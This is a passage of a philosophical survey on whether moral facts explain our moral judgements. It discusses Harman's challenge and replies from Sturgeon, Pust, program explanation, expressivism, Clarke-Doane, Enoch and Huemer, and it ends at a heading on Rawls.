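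We can still learn something by varying the case. Suppose a teacher marks "5 + 7 = 13" as wrong, and we wonder whether she did so because it *is* wrong. We can't ask what she would have done if 5 and 7 had made 13, but we can give her other sums. If she ticks the correct ones and crosses out the incorrect ones, we can reasonably say that she is responding to whether they are correct. In the same way, we can find out whether someone objects to killing the healthy man but not to taking organs from a donor who has died.

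However, to check the teacher's marking we need to know which sums are correct. To check the moral judge in the same way, we need to know which acts are wrong, and her judgements were supposed to help us find that out. A utilitarian and an opponent of the operation could each vary the case, use their own theory to say which versions are permissible, and conclude that their own judgements respond to wrongness. Varying the case can show which natural features a person is responding to, but not that those features make an act wrong.

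Pust also objects that Sturgeon isn't entitled to assume supervenience. Sturgeon claims to accept Harman's standard, by which we should believe only what helps to explain our judgements, but he defends supervenience by saying it is widely held. It is hard to see how a necessary truth about moral properties could be part of the cause of anyone's judgement. Sturgeon could answer that he is only asking what moral facts would explain if there were any, and that most people who believe in moral facts think they supervene. That seems a fair way to state the view he wants to test, but it doesn't meet Harman's standard. Pust thinks the standard is wrong, so he rejects Sturgeon's argument without accepting Harman's conclusion.

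### Dependence without explanation

Even if we accept Sturgeon's reading, one thing can depend on another in the way he describes without the other explaining it. A train crosses a bridge on a sunny day, shaking the bridge and casting a moving shadow on the river. If there had been no moving shadow, there would have been no train, and the bridge would not have shaken, but the shadow doesn't make the bridge shake. Judith Thomson and Nick Zangwill have raised this kind of objection against moral explanations.

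Harman made a similar reply to Sturgeon in 1986. According to Field, he asked for a believable account of how the actual wrongness of an act could help to explain someone's disapproval of it. The claim that wrongness alters the light coming from the act would not qualify, because nobody believes it. Moral epiphenomenalism is the view that an act's wrongness depends entirely on its natural features, and that these features cause everything the wrongness appears to cause. An epiphenomenalist can agree with Sturgeon that if the children had not been doing wrong, the passer-by would not have objected. She will say that the cat's pain both made the act wrong and caused the passer-by to object.

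Sturgeon replied that the same reasoning would rule out causal explanations in most of science. Chemical, biological and psychological facts all plausibly supervene on microphysical facts. If a fact that supervenes on others can never explain anything, then pain never makes anyone cry out and poverty never causes a riot. Hardly anyone accepts this, so Sturgeon wants a separate reason to think that moral facts explain nothing, given that we don't think this about pain.

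Alexander Miller, whom Field follows here, thinks this reply concedes too much. Sturgeon had treated passing his test as *sufficient* for relevance. But if epiphenomenalism is true, moral facts pass the test and still explain nothing. If that is even a coherent possibility, passing the test isn't enough. Miller seems right. But a flaw in the test doesn't show that moral facts are irrelevant, and Sturgeon is right that epiphenomenalists need an argument too.

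Perhaps they can get one from the difference between wrongness and temperature. We know that the temperature of a gas depends on the average kinetic energy of its molecules, and we can explain in detail how fast-moving molecules produce the effects we attribute to heat. People still disagree about what wrongness depends on, and Room 306 is one of the cases they disagree about. This difference makes Harman's demand reasonable, though it doesn't separate ethics from psychology very neatly. Philosophers also disagree about how pain depends on the brain, but few conclude that pain has no effects.

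### Whether simpler explanations are better

Sturgeon's test checks whether moral facts are relevant to an explanation. Leiter (2001), in *Moral facts and best explanations*, argues that this is the wrong question. Many moral realists argue that we should believe in moral properties because they belong to the *best* explanation of what we experience. Leiter objects that nobody has shown that they do, and he thinks that simpler explanations are better than moral ones.

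Schechter describes simpler explanations that don't appeal to moral facts: Hitler acted as he did because of his racism, paranoia and megalomania, and people opposed slavery because it caused great suffering. If these explanations work just as well, we should prefer them because they assume less.

Sturgeon answers that Hitler's depravity *consisted in* his beliefs and desires. Another of his examples is Midshipman Woodworth, who was supposed to lead a rescue of the Donner Party, a group trapped in the Sierra Nevada mountains. Sturgeon explains Woodworth's behaviour by saying that he was "no damned good". Pomona College spells this out: he was vain, indecisive, unwilling to keep his commitments, and indifferent to the people he was meant to help. If being no damned good consists in having such traits, then mentioning it doesn't add a further item to the explanation, just as saying that a glass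 contains water and also H₂O doesn't list two things.

This seems to answer the charge of extravagance, but it may make moral explanations too easy to give. Anyone could define "no damned good" as vain and indecisive and so on, and then claim to have explained Woodworth's behaviour morally. Sturgeon thinks people discovered that these traits make a man bad, as they discovered that water is H₂O, and that they could turn out to be mistaken. So he doesn't want to rely on a definition, but he then has to explain how people discover such things. Chemists can break water down into hydrogen and oxygen, but it is less clear how we could test whether a man with all of Woodworth's traits is bad.

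Another kind of non-moral explanation appeals to moral *beliefs*. Perhaps people rebel because they think they are victims of injustice, whether or not they are, just as Harman's boy whistled on Sunday because he thought it was wrong. Many historical explanations may work like this, but not all of them can. In Sinclair's example, a boy called Brian thrived because his parents treated him with decency, which could have helped him even if nobody in the family ever thought of it as decency. Even when beliefs about injustice cause a rebellion, we can still ask whether injustice helped cause those beliefs.

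### Program explanation

If all we learn from "he was depraved" is that he was racist, paranoid and megalomaniac, it would be better to name those traits. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit argue that we can sometimes learn more from a less detailed explanation than from a detailed one. Their theory covers explanations in general, and several writers have since applied it to ethics.

Jackson and Pettit consider a closed glass container that cracks when water is boiled in it. It is natural to say that it cracked because of the water's temperature. The momentum of a particular group of molecules broke a particular bond in the glass. The temperature didn't give those molecules their momentum in the way that a push would, and it didn't act on the glass alongside them. Anyone who knew all about the molecules and the relevant laws could have predicted the crack. If only the properties that directly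 produce an effect can be relevant to it, the temperature was irrelevant to the crack, which is absurd.

They conclude that a property can be causally relevant without itself producing the effect. The temperature *programs for* the crack, meaning it ensures that some molecules or other will have enough momentum to break the glass. An explanation that cites the temperature is a program explanation, and one that cites the actual molecules is a process explanation. The program explanation leaves out which molecules broke the glass, but we learn from it that the glass would have cracked even if different molecules had hit it.

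As a simpler example, suppose that Brian coughed and the orchestra's conductor was annoyed. If any cough would have annoyed her, the explanation "someone coughed" contains information that "Brian coughed" does not. If she only minds Brian's coughing, because she dislikes him, "someone coughed" is misleading.

David Brink had already reasoned this way about South Africa under apartheid, in a passage quoted in *The Explanationist Argument For Moral Realism* (Sinclair 2011). Particular social, economic and legal restrictions caused the country's instability and protests. But somewhat different restrictions would have done the same, and Brink says that the only thing all these possible restrictions have in common is that they are oppressive. Only listing the actual restrictions leaves out that the others would have had the same result.

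Brink's example is persuasive, but his own phrase was "racial oppression", which Sinclair replaces with "injustice" to fit his discussion. The change matters because "injustice" covers much more. A tax that slightly favours one region may be unjust without causing any protest. Something like "restrictions that humiliate and impoverish most of the population" may be better than "injustice" at picking out all and only the restrictions that would have led to protest. A sceptic would say that this description is not a moral one. Brink's claim that oppression is the only common factor therefore needs more support than a single example.

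The passer-by's judgement about the cat has a program explanation in terms of wrongness only if she would have objected to the children's act whichever way it had been wrong. She probably would have objected if they had been drowning the cat or beating a smaller child, but she might have noticed nothing if they had been playing with a stolen ball. "They were being cruel" therefore explains her judgement better than "they were doing wrong". It is unclear whether cruelty is itself a moral fact, since we could perhaps describe it in non-moral terms, as causing pain for fun.

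Even where a moral program explanation is informative, philosophers disagree about whether it supports moral realism. Miller and Mark Nelson agree that real properties must appear in the explanations that are best for someone who knows all the relevant facts. Miller thinks moral explanations fail this requirement, and Nelson thinks Miller hasn't shown that they do. Someone who knew every non-moral fact, including what would have happened under every other set of laws, might have no use for Brink's explanation. Similarly, a person who could follow every molecule might have no use for temperature, but we don't conclude that temperature is unreal, because we know how it is related to the molecules. So program explanation can show why people with limited knowledge would sometimes lose something by giving up moral explanations, but it doesn't provide the account of what wrongness is that Harman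 asked for.

### Moral explanation without moral realism

Some expressivists hold that we can accept moral explanations without accepting moral facts of the kind that realists believe in. They take moral judgements to express attitudes, but they still want to say that injustice causes revolutions.

Simon Blackburn suggests that we use moral words in explanations to point to the natural features behind them. When we say that a child thrived because of a decent upbringing, we are pointing to the things that caused him to thrive, such as his parents meeting his needs and responding to his attempts to communicate. We call the upbringing decent because it had features like these, but the decency isn't an additional cause.

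Sinclair develops this with the idea of a moral standard, which is a person's way of getting from the non-moral features of a situation to a moral verdict. Suppose someone says that injustice caused the Russian Revolution of 1917. If her standard counts unequal shares of resources as unjust, she is committed to saying that they caused the revolution. Another speaker may say the same words but regard unequal opportunities as the injustice. Although the two appear to agree, they disagree about what caused the revolution.

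The reverse can also happen. Sinclair imagines Cain, who blames the 2008 financial crisis on bankers' immorality, by which he means their greed. Ayn agrees that greed caused the crisis, but she regards greed as a virtue, so she says the bankers' virtue caused it. Their only disagreement is about what to think of greed.

Sturgeon objects that this makes moral explanations second-rate, because they get all their value from the non-moral explanations behind them. Sinclair replies that many good explanations work similarly, since "someone coughed" also depends on a particular person having coughed. Moral words can program for natural causes without referring to moral properties, as long as a standard governs their use. If several natural features would each count as unjust by the speaker's standard, the word "injustice" can convey that any of them would have led to the revolution, which an account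 of the actual cause leaves out.

Another expressivist, Allan Gibbard, has pointed out a limit to the comparison. If you understand how the movements of air molecules make up a storm, you can't accept that the molecules moved in that way and damaged a house while denying that a storm damaged it. But Cain can accept everything Ayn believes about greed and its effects and still reject her explanation without being confused. Sinclair answers that standards for using moral words allow more variation than standards for using weather words. That may be correct, but many realists want to deny this variation. They think at most one of the two standards is right about greed.

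Sinclair's argument therefore weakens the connection between moral explanation and moral realism, but it doesn't prove that expressivism is true. An expressivist could accept that some moral claims belong to good explanations, and so reject Harman's second premise, while still denying that there are any moral properties for us to detect. She would leave out moral claims only when explaining why people make moral judgements at all. Blackburn prefers to explain that by describing what moral talk does in people's lives.

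### Seeing that an act is wrong

Harman allowed that the passer-by makes a moral observation, but only in the sense that her judgement follows directly from seeing the children. Robert Audi and Sarah McGrath make the stronger claim that people can perceive wrongness. On Audi's account, wrongness need not affect our senses separately from the features that make an act wrong. We see that the act is wrong by seeing those features, much as we see that a man is angry by seeing his face and gestures.

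This fits how the passer-by would describe her experience, and it explains why she doesn't seem to work out her verdict step by step. But it mostly leaves Harman's question unanswered. The man's anger causes his expression, so the expression is evidence of it. The cat's pain is part of what makes the treatment wrong, and isn't caused by the wrongness. Someone who doesn't care about cats could see all the same features and fail to see any wrongness, and that person and the passer-by could each say that the other's upbringing had distorted what they saw.

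McGrath argues that moral perception is better than its rivals at explaining how ordinary people know that some things are wrong. Wodak (2019), in *Moral perception, inference, and intuition*, replies that she has overlooked or underestimated several rivals. One is that the passer-by might know the act is wrong by inferring it from what she sees and what she already believes. Wodak thinks this view can survive McGrath's objections. If it can't, he says, we should prefer the view that the passer-by knows it by intuition.

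If people do perceive wrongness, they may be justified in believing in it even if it explains nothing. Schechter points out that a claim that is already part of our evidence doesn't also have to explain the rest of it. We use the vapour trail we see to support a theory about protons, but we don't usually ask what the trail explains before we believe in it. The perceptual view therefore does more to challenge Harman's demand for explanation than to meet it. It would meet the demand only if the passer-by's perception depended on the wrongness in some way that her upbringing and the cat's pain could not account for.

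### What naturalists and non-naturalists can claim

Moral naturalists think that moral properties are natural properties, and Harman's challenge affects the two main kinds of naturalist differently. A reductive naturalist identifies each moral property with some natural property that we can also describe in other terms. Suppose that being right just is doing the most to satisfy people's preferences. Preferences explain a great deal of what people do, so we already have good reason to believe in them. Schechter says that rightness would not then need to explain anything *more* to belong in our picture of the world. A reductive naturalist can therefore answer the challenge if she has the right reduction, but it is difficult to show that she has. The reduction to preferences, for example, seems to favour cutting up the man in Room 306 for his organs.

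Sturgeon is usually described as a non-reductive naturalist. He thinks that wrongness is a natural property, but it can take too many forms for us to identify it with any one of them. Lying, theft and unprovoked violence can all be wrong without sharing a natural feature that we could name in non-moral terms. Supporters of this view often compare it with biology. Being an organism may not be the same as having any one physical structure, but biologists still use organisms to explain things. A non-reductive naturalist has to show that moral properties explain something in their own right, so she needs cases like Brink's to succeed.

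Non-naturalists believe that moral properties are real but not natural. They usually accept that natural events have only natural causes, so they can't say that Hitler's depravity caused his orders. When they offer moral explanations of what people do, they will probably treat these as shorthand for natural causes. They might still use program explanation, since a property can ensure that some cause is present without causing anything itself. But Schechter notes that adding a new kind of fact to our picture of the world needs more justification than adding another natural fact, so Leiter's demand for simplicity counts more heavily against non-naturalists.

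Non-naturalists can still say that moral principles explain why particular acts are wrong. Fogal and Risberg describe this as a non-causal explanation, like saying that a barn is red because it is crimson. They hold that an act's natural features and a general moral principle together make the act wrong. This explains why the act is wrong, but not why the passer-by thinks it is. A non-naturalist who wants to treat her judgement as evidence therefore has to reject Harman's first premise and argue that we can be justified in believing a moral claim that doesn't help explain our judgements.

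## Must evidence be explained by what it supports?

Harman's first premise is that, apart from reports of her own judgements, a person is justified in believing only what belongs to the best explanation of those judgements. We can call this the explanatory requirement. If it is false, the passer-by may be justified in thinking that the children are doing wrong even if the wrongness explains nothing.

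The requirement is attractive for beliefs about the physical world. Suppose you hear scratching at night and conclude that there is a mouse in the wall. In the morning you find a branch that rubs against the house whenever the wind blows. The branch explains the noise, so you have lost your reason for thinking there is a mouse, though there may still be one. Harman applied this standard to the whole external world in a 1984 essay that Pust quotes. He wrote that we can't plausibly explain why we have our ordinary factual beliefs without supposing that we perceive and handle objects that exist apart from us.

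The requirement is too strict even for physical beliefs. MIT OpenCourseWare's *What's your evidence?* (2005) gives the example of Smith, who stays out in the sun all day. This is evidence that he will have sunburn tomorrow, but tomorrow's sunburn doesn't explain why he stayed out today. Harman could repair the requirement by allowing us to believe whatever our best explanations make probable. We believe that sunlight damages skin because this explains past burns, and we can use that belief to predict Smith's. The repair doesn't help the passer-by much, because her upbringing and the cat's pain make it probable that the act is wrong only if we add a moral principle, and a sceptic will ask what supports that principle.

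McGrath rejects the requirement in ethics, and philosophers of science disagree about how explanation bears on confirmation in general. William Roche and Elliott Sober argue that "there is nothing special about explanatoriness" in confirmation. Lange (2023), in *A false dichotomy in denying explanatoriness any role in confirmation*, argues against them that explanation does have a special role. Even if Lange is right, that isn't enough to establish Harman's requirement, because the fact that a hypothesis explains something could be one good reason to believe it without being the only kind of reason there is.

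### What else the requirement rules out

Pust first argues against the requirement by showing how many other beliefs we would have to give up if we accepted it. He takes his examples from Alvin Goldman, who asked why metaphysicians should trust their intuitions. An intuition here is a judgement, like ours about Room 306, that someone makes on considering a case and does not infer from anything else.

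For example, many people find it intuitive, as Saul Kripke did, that you could not have had different parents. Goldman suggests that this comes from the way our minds keep track of individuals. Another intuition is that removing one grain of sand never turns a heap into something that isn't a heap, which seems to force us to say that a single grain is a heap. Goldman's explanation is that we tend to sort things into two classes with nothing in between, and to put things that barely differ in the same class. Neither explanation depends on whether the intuition is true. By the explanatory requirement, then, nobody is justified in believing that you could not have had different parents. (Goldman told Pust that he doesn't accept the general requirement. In print he tentatively defended something weaker, that if we can fully explain an intuition without the supposed fact, there is a presumption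 against it.)

The same reasoning applies to judgements about justification. Suppose a juror decides that a defendant is guilty because he dislikes the man's face, and we judge that his belief is unjustified. On Goldman's account, we do this by comparing how the juror formed his belief with a mental list of good and bad ways of forming beliefs. This would explain our judgement whether or not his belief really is unjustified. Pust points out that the requirement therefore implies that nobody is justified in believing anything about which beliefs are justified, though Goldman didn't draw a sceptical conclusion himself.

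### Pust's self-defeat argument

The explanatory requirement is itself a claim about which beliefs are justified. Pust uses this against it in two ways.

Pust first asks what could support the requirement. Its defenders might say that it is simply intuitive, but many people don't find it so, especially once they see how much it rules out. Defenders might instead infer it from our intuitions about particular beliefs. Harman used this method in *Thought* (1973), where he looked for principles of reasoning by consulting intuitive judgements about when people know things. Pust thinks that this method doesn't support the requirement. We find it intuitive that the physicist is justified in believing in the proton, but also that we are justified in believing that torturing someone for fun is wrong. The requirement looks plausible only if we leave out cases like the torture one.

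Pust also has a more basic objection, which would hold even if all the intuitions favoured Harman. To infer the requirement from these intuitions, we have to treat their *contents* as evidence. We reason from the claim that the physicist's belief is justified, not from the fact that we judged it to be. Harman wouldn't let the passer-by reason in the same way from the claim that burning the cat is wrong.

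Even the word "explanation" creates a difficulty. We can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the height of the sun, but intuitively the shadow doesn't explain the pole's height. Philosophers use this intuition against the theory that to explain something is to deduce it from laws and particular facts. Pust doubts that anyone could work out what explanation is without such intuitions.

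His second argument doesn't depend on how anyone came to accept the requirement:

1. Apart from reports of her own judgements, a person is justified in believing only what belongs to the best explanation of those judgements.
2. The explanatory requirement is not a report of anyone's judgement.
3. The explanatory requirement is not part of the best explanation of anyone's judgements.
4. So nobody is justified in believing the explanatory requirement.

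Step 1 is the requirement itself, and step 2 is obvious. Step 3 holds even for Harman's own writing. His *accepting* the requirement explains a good deal of what he wrote, whether or not the requirement is true, just as the boy's belief about whistling on Sundays explained his whistling. Pust adds that if the defenders found a way for the truth of the requirement to explain our judgements, moral claims could probably explain them in the same way.

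This doesn't prove that the requirement is false. It could be raining on some distant planet even if nobody is justified in believing that it is. But Harman needs the requirement as a premise, and a premise that nobody has any reason to believe, by his own standard, can't give us a reason to accept his conclusion.

Pust's argument seems to succeed against a requirement that covers every belief. Harman's defenders could narrow the requirement by exempting whatever we need to find and compare explanations. To decide that the branch explains the noise better than a mouse would, we need logic and some standards for judging explanations, but no claims about right and wrong. The requirement could be one of those standards, so it would no longer rule itself out. Pust allows that a more selective scepticism might work if its supporters can show a difference between moral intuitions and intuitions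 about justification.

Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, whom Pust cites, argued in 1988 that standards for good explanations are evaluative. Anyone who uses them already believes in some evaluative facts, and moral facts might be of the same general kind. This makes moral facts seem less peculiar, but it gives us no reason to believe in any particular one. A bigger problem for Harman may be that, with the exemption, his defenders would be saying that we can be justified in believing something because we need it for an activity we can't give up, and explaining things may not be the only such activity.

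### Using the requirement without believing it

The sceptic has another reply, which Pust credits to Robert Cummins and William Lycan. A lawyer can use a witness's own testimony to discredit him without trusting him. Similarly, the sceptic could use the requirement only to show that relying on intuitions leads to absurdity.

She asks us to suppose that we are justified in believing whatever is intuitive. The explanatory requirement is intuitive, so we are justified in believing it. But if the requirement is true, being intuitive doesn't justify a belief. We are therefore justified in believing that intuitions justify nothing. Once we are justified in thinking that some evidence is worthless, it can no longer justify any belief. The supposition that intuitions justify beliefs therefore implies that they don't.

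Pust replies that Harman and Goldman don't argue this way, and that it wouldn't serve their purposes, because they want to keep their beliefs about the physical world while doubting intuitions elsewhere. Their only support for the requirement is that it was supposed to explain why the physicist's belief is better justified than the passer-by's, and they would lose that support if the sceptic's argument worked.

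He also denies that the argument works. He has already disputed its second step, that the requirement is intuitive. Even if it is somewhat intuitive, other evidence can outweigh the support an intuition gives. Most of us have strong intuitions that particular moral and logical beliefs are justified, and these count against the requirement, just as our judgement about Room 306 counts against always saving the greater number. The sceptic can still keep the general claim and give up our judgements about the cases, as the utilitarian does. But she then has to show that the requirement is more credible than all the judgements it conflicts with, and it seems unlikely to be.

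### Nagel on reasons

Thomas Nagel (1980) rejected the requirement on different grounds in *The Limits of Objectivity*. J. L. Mackie had told him in discussion that we have no reason to believe in values and reasons, because they are not needed to explain anything that happens. Nagel replied that this begs the question. A claim that someone has a reason to do something is a claim about what counts in favour of doing it. If we assume that only what appears in the best explanatory picture of the world is real, we have already assumed that there are no irreducible truths about reasons.

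Nagel's main example is pain. He thinks pain is bad just in the sense that anyone who looks at the world objectively has a reason to want it to stop, whoever is suffering. Its badness isn't a mysterious extra property that all pains have. Someone with a burn badly wants the pain to end, and nobody had to teach him to want this. Nagel admits it doesn't follow that the pain is bad from anyone else's point of view. But he thinks that, once we take the possibility seriously, this is by far the most natural thing to believe, and that anyone who denies it needs an argument.

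Sturgeon complained in 1984 that this "retreat" makes it harder to fit moral knowledge into "anything like a causal theory of knowledge", which he found plausible for many other cases. He has a point, since it would be convenient to have one account of how we know about both protons and wrongs. But some philosophers will think this disadvantage of Nagel's view is acceptable. Sturgeon doesn't consistently avoid it himself, since he relied on supervenience in his reply to Harman.

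Nagel's reply is one of many attempts to show that sceptics are asking for the wrong thing. Tilley (2020), in *Moral Explanations of Moral Beliefs*, describes this as an influential tradition and critically examines a recent example by Elizabeth Tropman. The danger is that the same reply could protect claims we should reject. An astrologer could say that claims about destiny are not claims about the best explanation of anything either. Nagel needs a further argument for taking reasons more seriously than destiny, and he partly supplies one by appealing to explanation after all. Later in the lecture he says that people reach a good deal of moral agreement despite strong pressures against it. He thinks this suggests that we perceive reasons, often inaccurately, and that this is part of the explanation of why things seem valuable to us. Harman would ask why upbringing and shared interests don't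 explain the agreement just as well.

### How mathematics gets its support

Mathematics is the most important test of the requirement, because hardly anyone is willing to give it up and numbers don't cause anything. Harman answered that mathematics helps to explain physical observations, such as the detector's total of twelve particles.

This example is too simple to show what he wants, because we can count particles without mentioning numbers. If *Px* means that *x* is a particle in the detector, we can express "there are exactly two particles" as

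$$\exists x \exists y\,\big[Px \wedge Py \wedge x \neq y \wedge \forall z\,(Pz \rightarrow (z = x \vee z = y))\big]$$

In words, there is a particle *x* and a different particle *y*, and every particle is one or the other. Longer formulas of the same kind can express "exactly five", "exactly seven" and "exactly twelve". It is then a truth of logic that if there were exactly five particles in the morning and exactly seven others in the afternoon, there were exactly twelve altogether. In *Justification and Explanation in Mathematics and Morality*, Clarke-Doane (2015) mentions that he has used logical truths like these to explain why beliefs about arithmetic are useful.

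More advanced physics is a better example for Harman because its mathematical structures are much harder to remove. W. V. O. Quine and Hilary Putnam argued that science can't do without mathematical objects, so anyone who believes what scientists say should also believe in those objects. In 1980, Hartry Field tried to show that Newtonian physics could be restated without them, but it is unclear whether anyone could do the same for current theories.

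Even if Quine and Putnam are right, their argument supports only the mathematics that scientists use. Set theorists study infinite sets far larger than any that physicists have needed. As Clarke-Doane notes, Quine accepted this consequence and called this part of mathematics "mathematical recreation". Someone who shares Harman's standard should probably say the same. A set theorist's sense that an axiom is obvious would then be no better evidence than the passer-by's judgement, unless somebody finds a use for the axiom in physics.

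Clarke-Doane also distinguishes how we can justify our beliefs about a subject from how those beliefs come to be reliable, two questions that philosophers often treat as one. We can answer both for the physicist's belief in a proton, because the proton explains the trail and the trail causes the belief. The usefulness of mathematics in physics may justify a physicist in believing in numbers, but we still don't know how people manage to have mostly correct beliefs about objects that don't affect them. Arithmetic is part of the background of any explanation, including any explanation of why we believe in arithmetic, so it meets the explanatory requirement very easily, and very differently from a proton that leaves a trail.

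### Clarke-Doane's comparison

Clarke-Doane compared the two subjects in his book *Morality and Mathematics* (2020). According to his summary in *Précis of Morality and Mathematics* (2024), our mathematical beliefs are no more self-evident, provable or empirically justified than our moral beliefs. Someone who rejects moral realism because she can't see how we could know moral facts should therefore reject mathematical realism too.

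Mathematicians prove theorems from axioms, but they need some other reason to accept the axioms. We can also prove that the doctor must not operate, if we start from the axiom that nobody may kill an innocent person. So proofs don't give mathematics the obvious advantage that James Rachels describes in a passage quoted by Clarke-Doane (2014) in *Moral Epistemology*. Mathematics does have a different advantage, which is that mathematicians agree with one another more than moral philosophers do.

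Paul Horwich objects that we can justify ordinary mathematics by its role in science, whereas nobody has established how to justify moral claims. He accepts that being indispensable to explanations isn't enough to justify a mathematical theory, and adds that we must also interpret the theory as being about physical things, as when physicists use a geometry to describe spacetime. Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, answers that outside classical mechanics we can't usefully separate physical things from mathematical ones. In the standard theory of particle physics, for example, charged particles "curve" abstract internal spaces and respond to the curvature. He sees no reason to think that reliable beliefs about these spaces are easier to have than reliable beliefs about sets.

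This answer shows that Horwich's line is hard to draw, but it doesn't remove the difference that Harman noticed. Physicists have used instruments to test theories that contain this mathematics, and some of the predictions could have failed. Whatever support the mathematics gets from these tests, moral principles don't seem to get similar support from them.

Clarke-Doane himself thinks the two subjects differ, but in another respect. Euclid's parallel postulate implies that through a point not on a given line there is exactly one line parallel to it. This is false in other consistent geometries. We can accept all these geometries, including Euclid's, as pure mathematics, since each is true of its own structures. He thinks we can treat most disputes about the axioms of set theory the same way. We can't accept both sides of the dispute over Room 306, because the doctor can't both operate and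 not operate.

### Enoch on deliberation

David Enoch accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that moral facts explain nothing. In *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism* (2007), he argues that we should still believe in normative truths (truths about reasons and what we ought to do) because we can't deliberate without them. He models this on Quine and Putnam's argument about numbers. He thinks that if we may believe in numbers because we need them to explain things, we may also believe in normative truths because we need them to decide what to do.

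Enoch's argument depends on what deciding is like. A doctor with six injured patients and too few staff may agonise over whom to treat first. She is trying to find the option she has most reason to choose, so she takes it for granted that some answers are better than others. Waiting to see which option she ends up wanting most would not settle her question, and neither would tossing a coin. She can't easily stop deliberating, just as she can't easily stop trying to understand what happens around her. Enoch concludes that being indispensable to deliberation is as respectable a ground for belief as being indispensable to explanation.

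Worsnip, in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*, rejects this analogy. The two cases do differ. When we say that a proton is indispensable to explaining a trail, we mean that the proton itself is part of what happened, whereas the doctor seems to need only the *belief* that some answers are better. A climber may need to believe that he can jump a gap to jump it well, but his need isn't evidence that he can. Enoch could reply that explanation has the same problem. We want the world to be intelligible, and we assume that good explanations tend to be true, but wanting this doesn't make it so. If Enoch is right, Harman has no better answer than he does to someone who asks why we should trust our best explanations. That would put both methods in doubt unless we can be entitled to rely on a method because we can't do without it.

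It is also unclear how much the doctor has to believe. Robust realism, the view Enoch defends, is that normative truths are irreducible, don't hold because of anything more basic, and don't depend on anyone's psychology. *Deliberative indispensability and epistemic justification* describes him as arguing that deliberation requires belief in such facts. But a woman choosing between two trains can compare their times and fares with what she wants, and decide without any view about irreducible truths. An expressivist doctor would also agonise over her patients. Perhaps she is then inconsistent, but Enoch would have to do more to show this than point out that she deliberates.

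Enoch has also answered critics who say he has misunderstood the mathematical argument. Quine thought that evidence supports a scientific theory as a whole, including its mathematics, and nothing in ethics seems to correspond to this. In *Indispensability Arguments in Metaethics*, his reply to Alan Baker and Mary Leng, Enoch answers that an indispensability argument doesn't need Quine's assumption.

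In his 2024 replies, Clarke-Doane raises a more serious challenge, though he directs it at moral realists in general. Suppose we ought not to cut up the man in Room 306. We can describe a rival property, "ought*", that fits a utilitarian's verdicts, so that we ought* to cut him up. Another community might use "ought*" as we use "ought", to praise and blame people and to guide what they do. A doctor could know all the facts about both properties and still wonder whether to do what she ought or what she ought*. Clarke-Doane concludes that no fact can settle what to do, because we settle that ourselves.

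McGrath answered Clarke-Doane in the same exchange that some facts settle questions like this, since the fact that something will happen settles whether to expect it. Clarke-Doane replied that we can't derive even what we *ought* to expect from what will happen. He added that someone who sees a drowning child needs to know that the child will die without help and that she can help, but doesn't need to check whether helping would also be good. If this is right, normative truths look much less indispensable to her decision than Enoch thinks. Enoch can say that she is already treating the child's danger as a reason, even if she never uses the word. Both descriptions fit what she does, so the example doesn't favor either one.

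In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) again contrasts deliberation with science, and criticises Enoch for suggesting that moral realists needn't worry about whether abstract objects such as properties exist. That question matters here because if there are as many properties as ways of sorting acts, "ought" will have plenty of rivals.

### Seemings as evidence

Michael Huemer defends phenomenal conservatism, an account of evidence on which the passer-by needs neither an explanation nor an argument from deliberation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism* says that if something seems to a person to be so, she thereby has at least some justification for believing it, as long as there are no defeaters, which are reasons to think that the belief is false or that the seeming is untrustworthy.

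Seemings are different from beliefs. A straight stick looks bent in water even to someone who knows it is straight. Seemings also needn't involve the senses. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012), it seems true to most people, when they think about it, that a fully rational person does not believe both a statement and its negation. Huemer (2005), in *Ethical Intuitionism*, calls the way things seem to us before we reason about them an "initial appearance" and counts ethical intuitions among these appearances. On this view, because it seems to the passer-by that burning the cat is wrong, she has some justification for believing that it is, without first having to show that the wrongness caused her thought.

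Huemer supports the principle with a self-defeat argument. People who reject it do so because of how things seem to them, for example because it seems absurd that a prejudice could justify anything. If appearances justify nothing, their rejection is unjustified too. Mizrahi objects that rival theories can have self-defeat arguments too. Someone who thinks a belief is justified only if a reliable process produced it could say that her critics' objections are worthless unless a reliable process produced them. Huemer thinks these parallel arguments are unsound, and Mizrahi disagrees. Even if everyone who argues must trust some appearances, it doesn't follow that every appearance deserves some trust.

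Prejudice is the hardest case for the principle. Suppose it seems to a landlord that members of a certain minority are dishonest. Huemer's principle gives him some justification for believing this if he has no defeaters. The usual reply is that someone like him nearly always has defeaters. He has met honest members of the group, he knows that other people disagree with him, and he may know that he learned his suspicions from his father. The principle gives only provisional support, and Fullmer reports in *Moral Realists and the Problem of Moral Knowledge* that Huemer says a rational person doesn't believe everything that seems true to her.

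This deals with the ordinary landlord, but not with one who grew up in an isolated village where everyone shared the prejudice and nobody ever met a member of the minority. Huemer's supporters can say that this man's belief is false but not irrational, just as it isn't irrational for someone who has seen only doctored photographs to trust them. That is a fair answer about his beliefs, but his actions raise a harder problem. It may also seem to him that he ought to drive a family out of their home. If he is justified in believing that he ought to, it is hard to see why he wouldn't be justified in doing it. Huemer's supporters could deny that the justification carries over from belief to action, but they would need to explain why the way things seem to a person matters so much more for justifying beliefs than for justifying actions.

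Seemings can also reflect what a person already believes. A woman who suspects her neighbour may see his smile as a sneer, and then take the sneer as further evidence against him. Similarly, if the act seems wrong to the passer-by only because she already accepts a principle against cruelty, she can't use the seeming as additional support for that principle without counting the same conviction twice.

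Nor do we have to be moral realists to trust moral seemings. *Ethics and Perception* argues, against Huemer, that realism and scepticism aren't the only options, and that the positions in between are much more credible in ethics than they are for sense perception. An expressivist can trust her reaction to the burning cat as a starting point for deciding what to condemn. Huemer's principle may therefore entitle the passer-by to her judgement without settling what kind of fact, if any, it is about. Whether she keeps that entitlement depends on what counts as a defeater, and in particular on whether learning where her moral sensibility came from is enough to defeat it.

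## Which moral judgements deserve weight

If some moral judgements are evidence about right and wrong, they may not all be equally good evidence. Huemer's account gives some initial support to whatever seems true to a person, including a bribed judge's impression that the defendant deserves to go free. John Rawls tried to say which judgements deserve weight before we have settled on any moral theory.

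### Rawls's considered judgements

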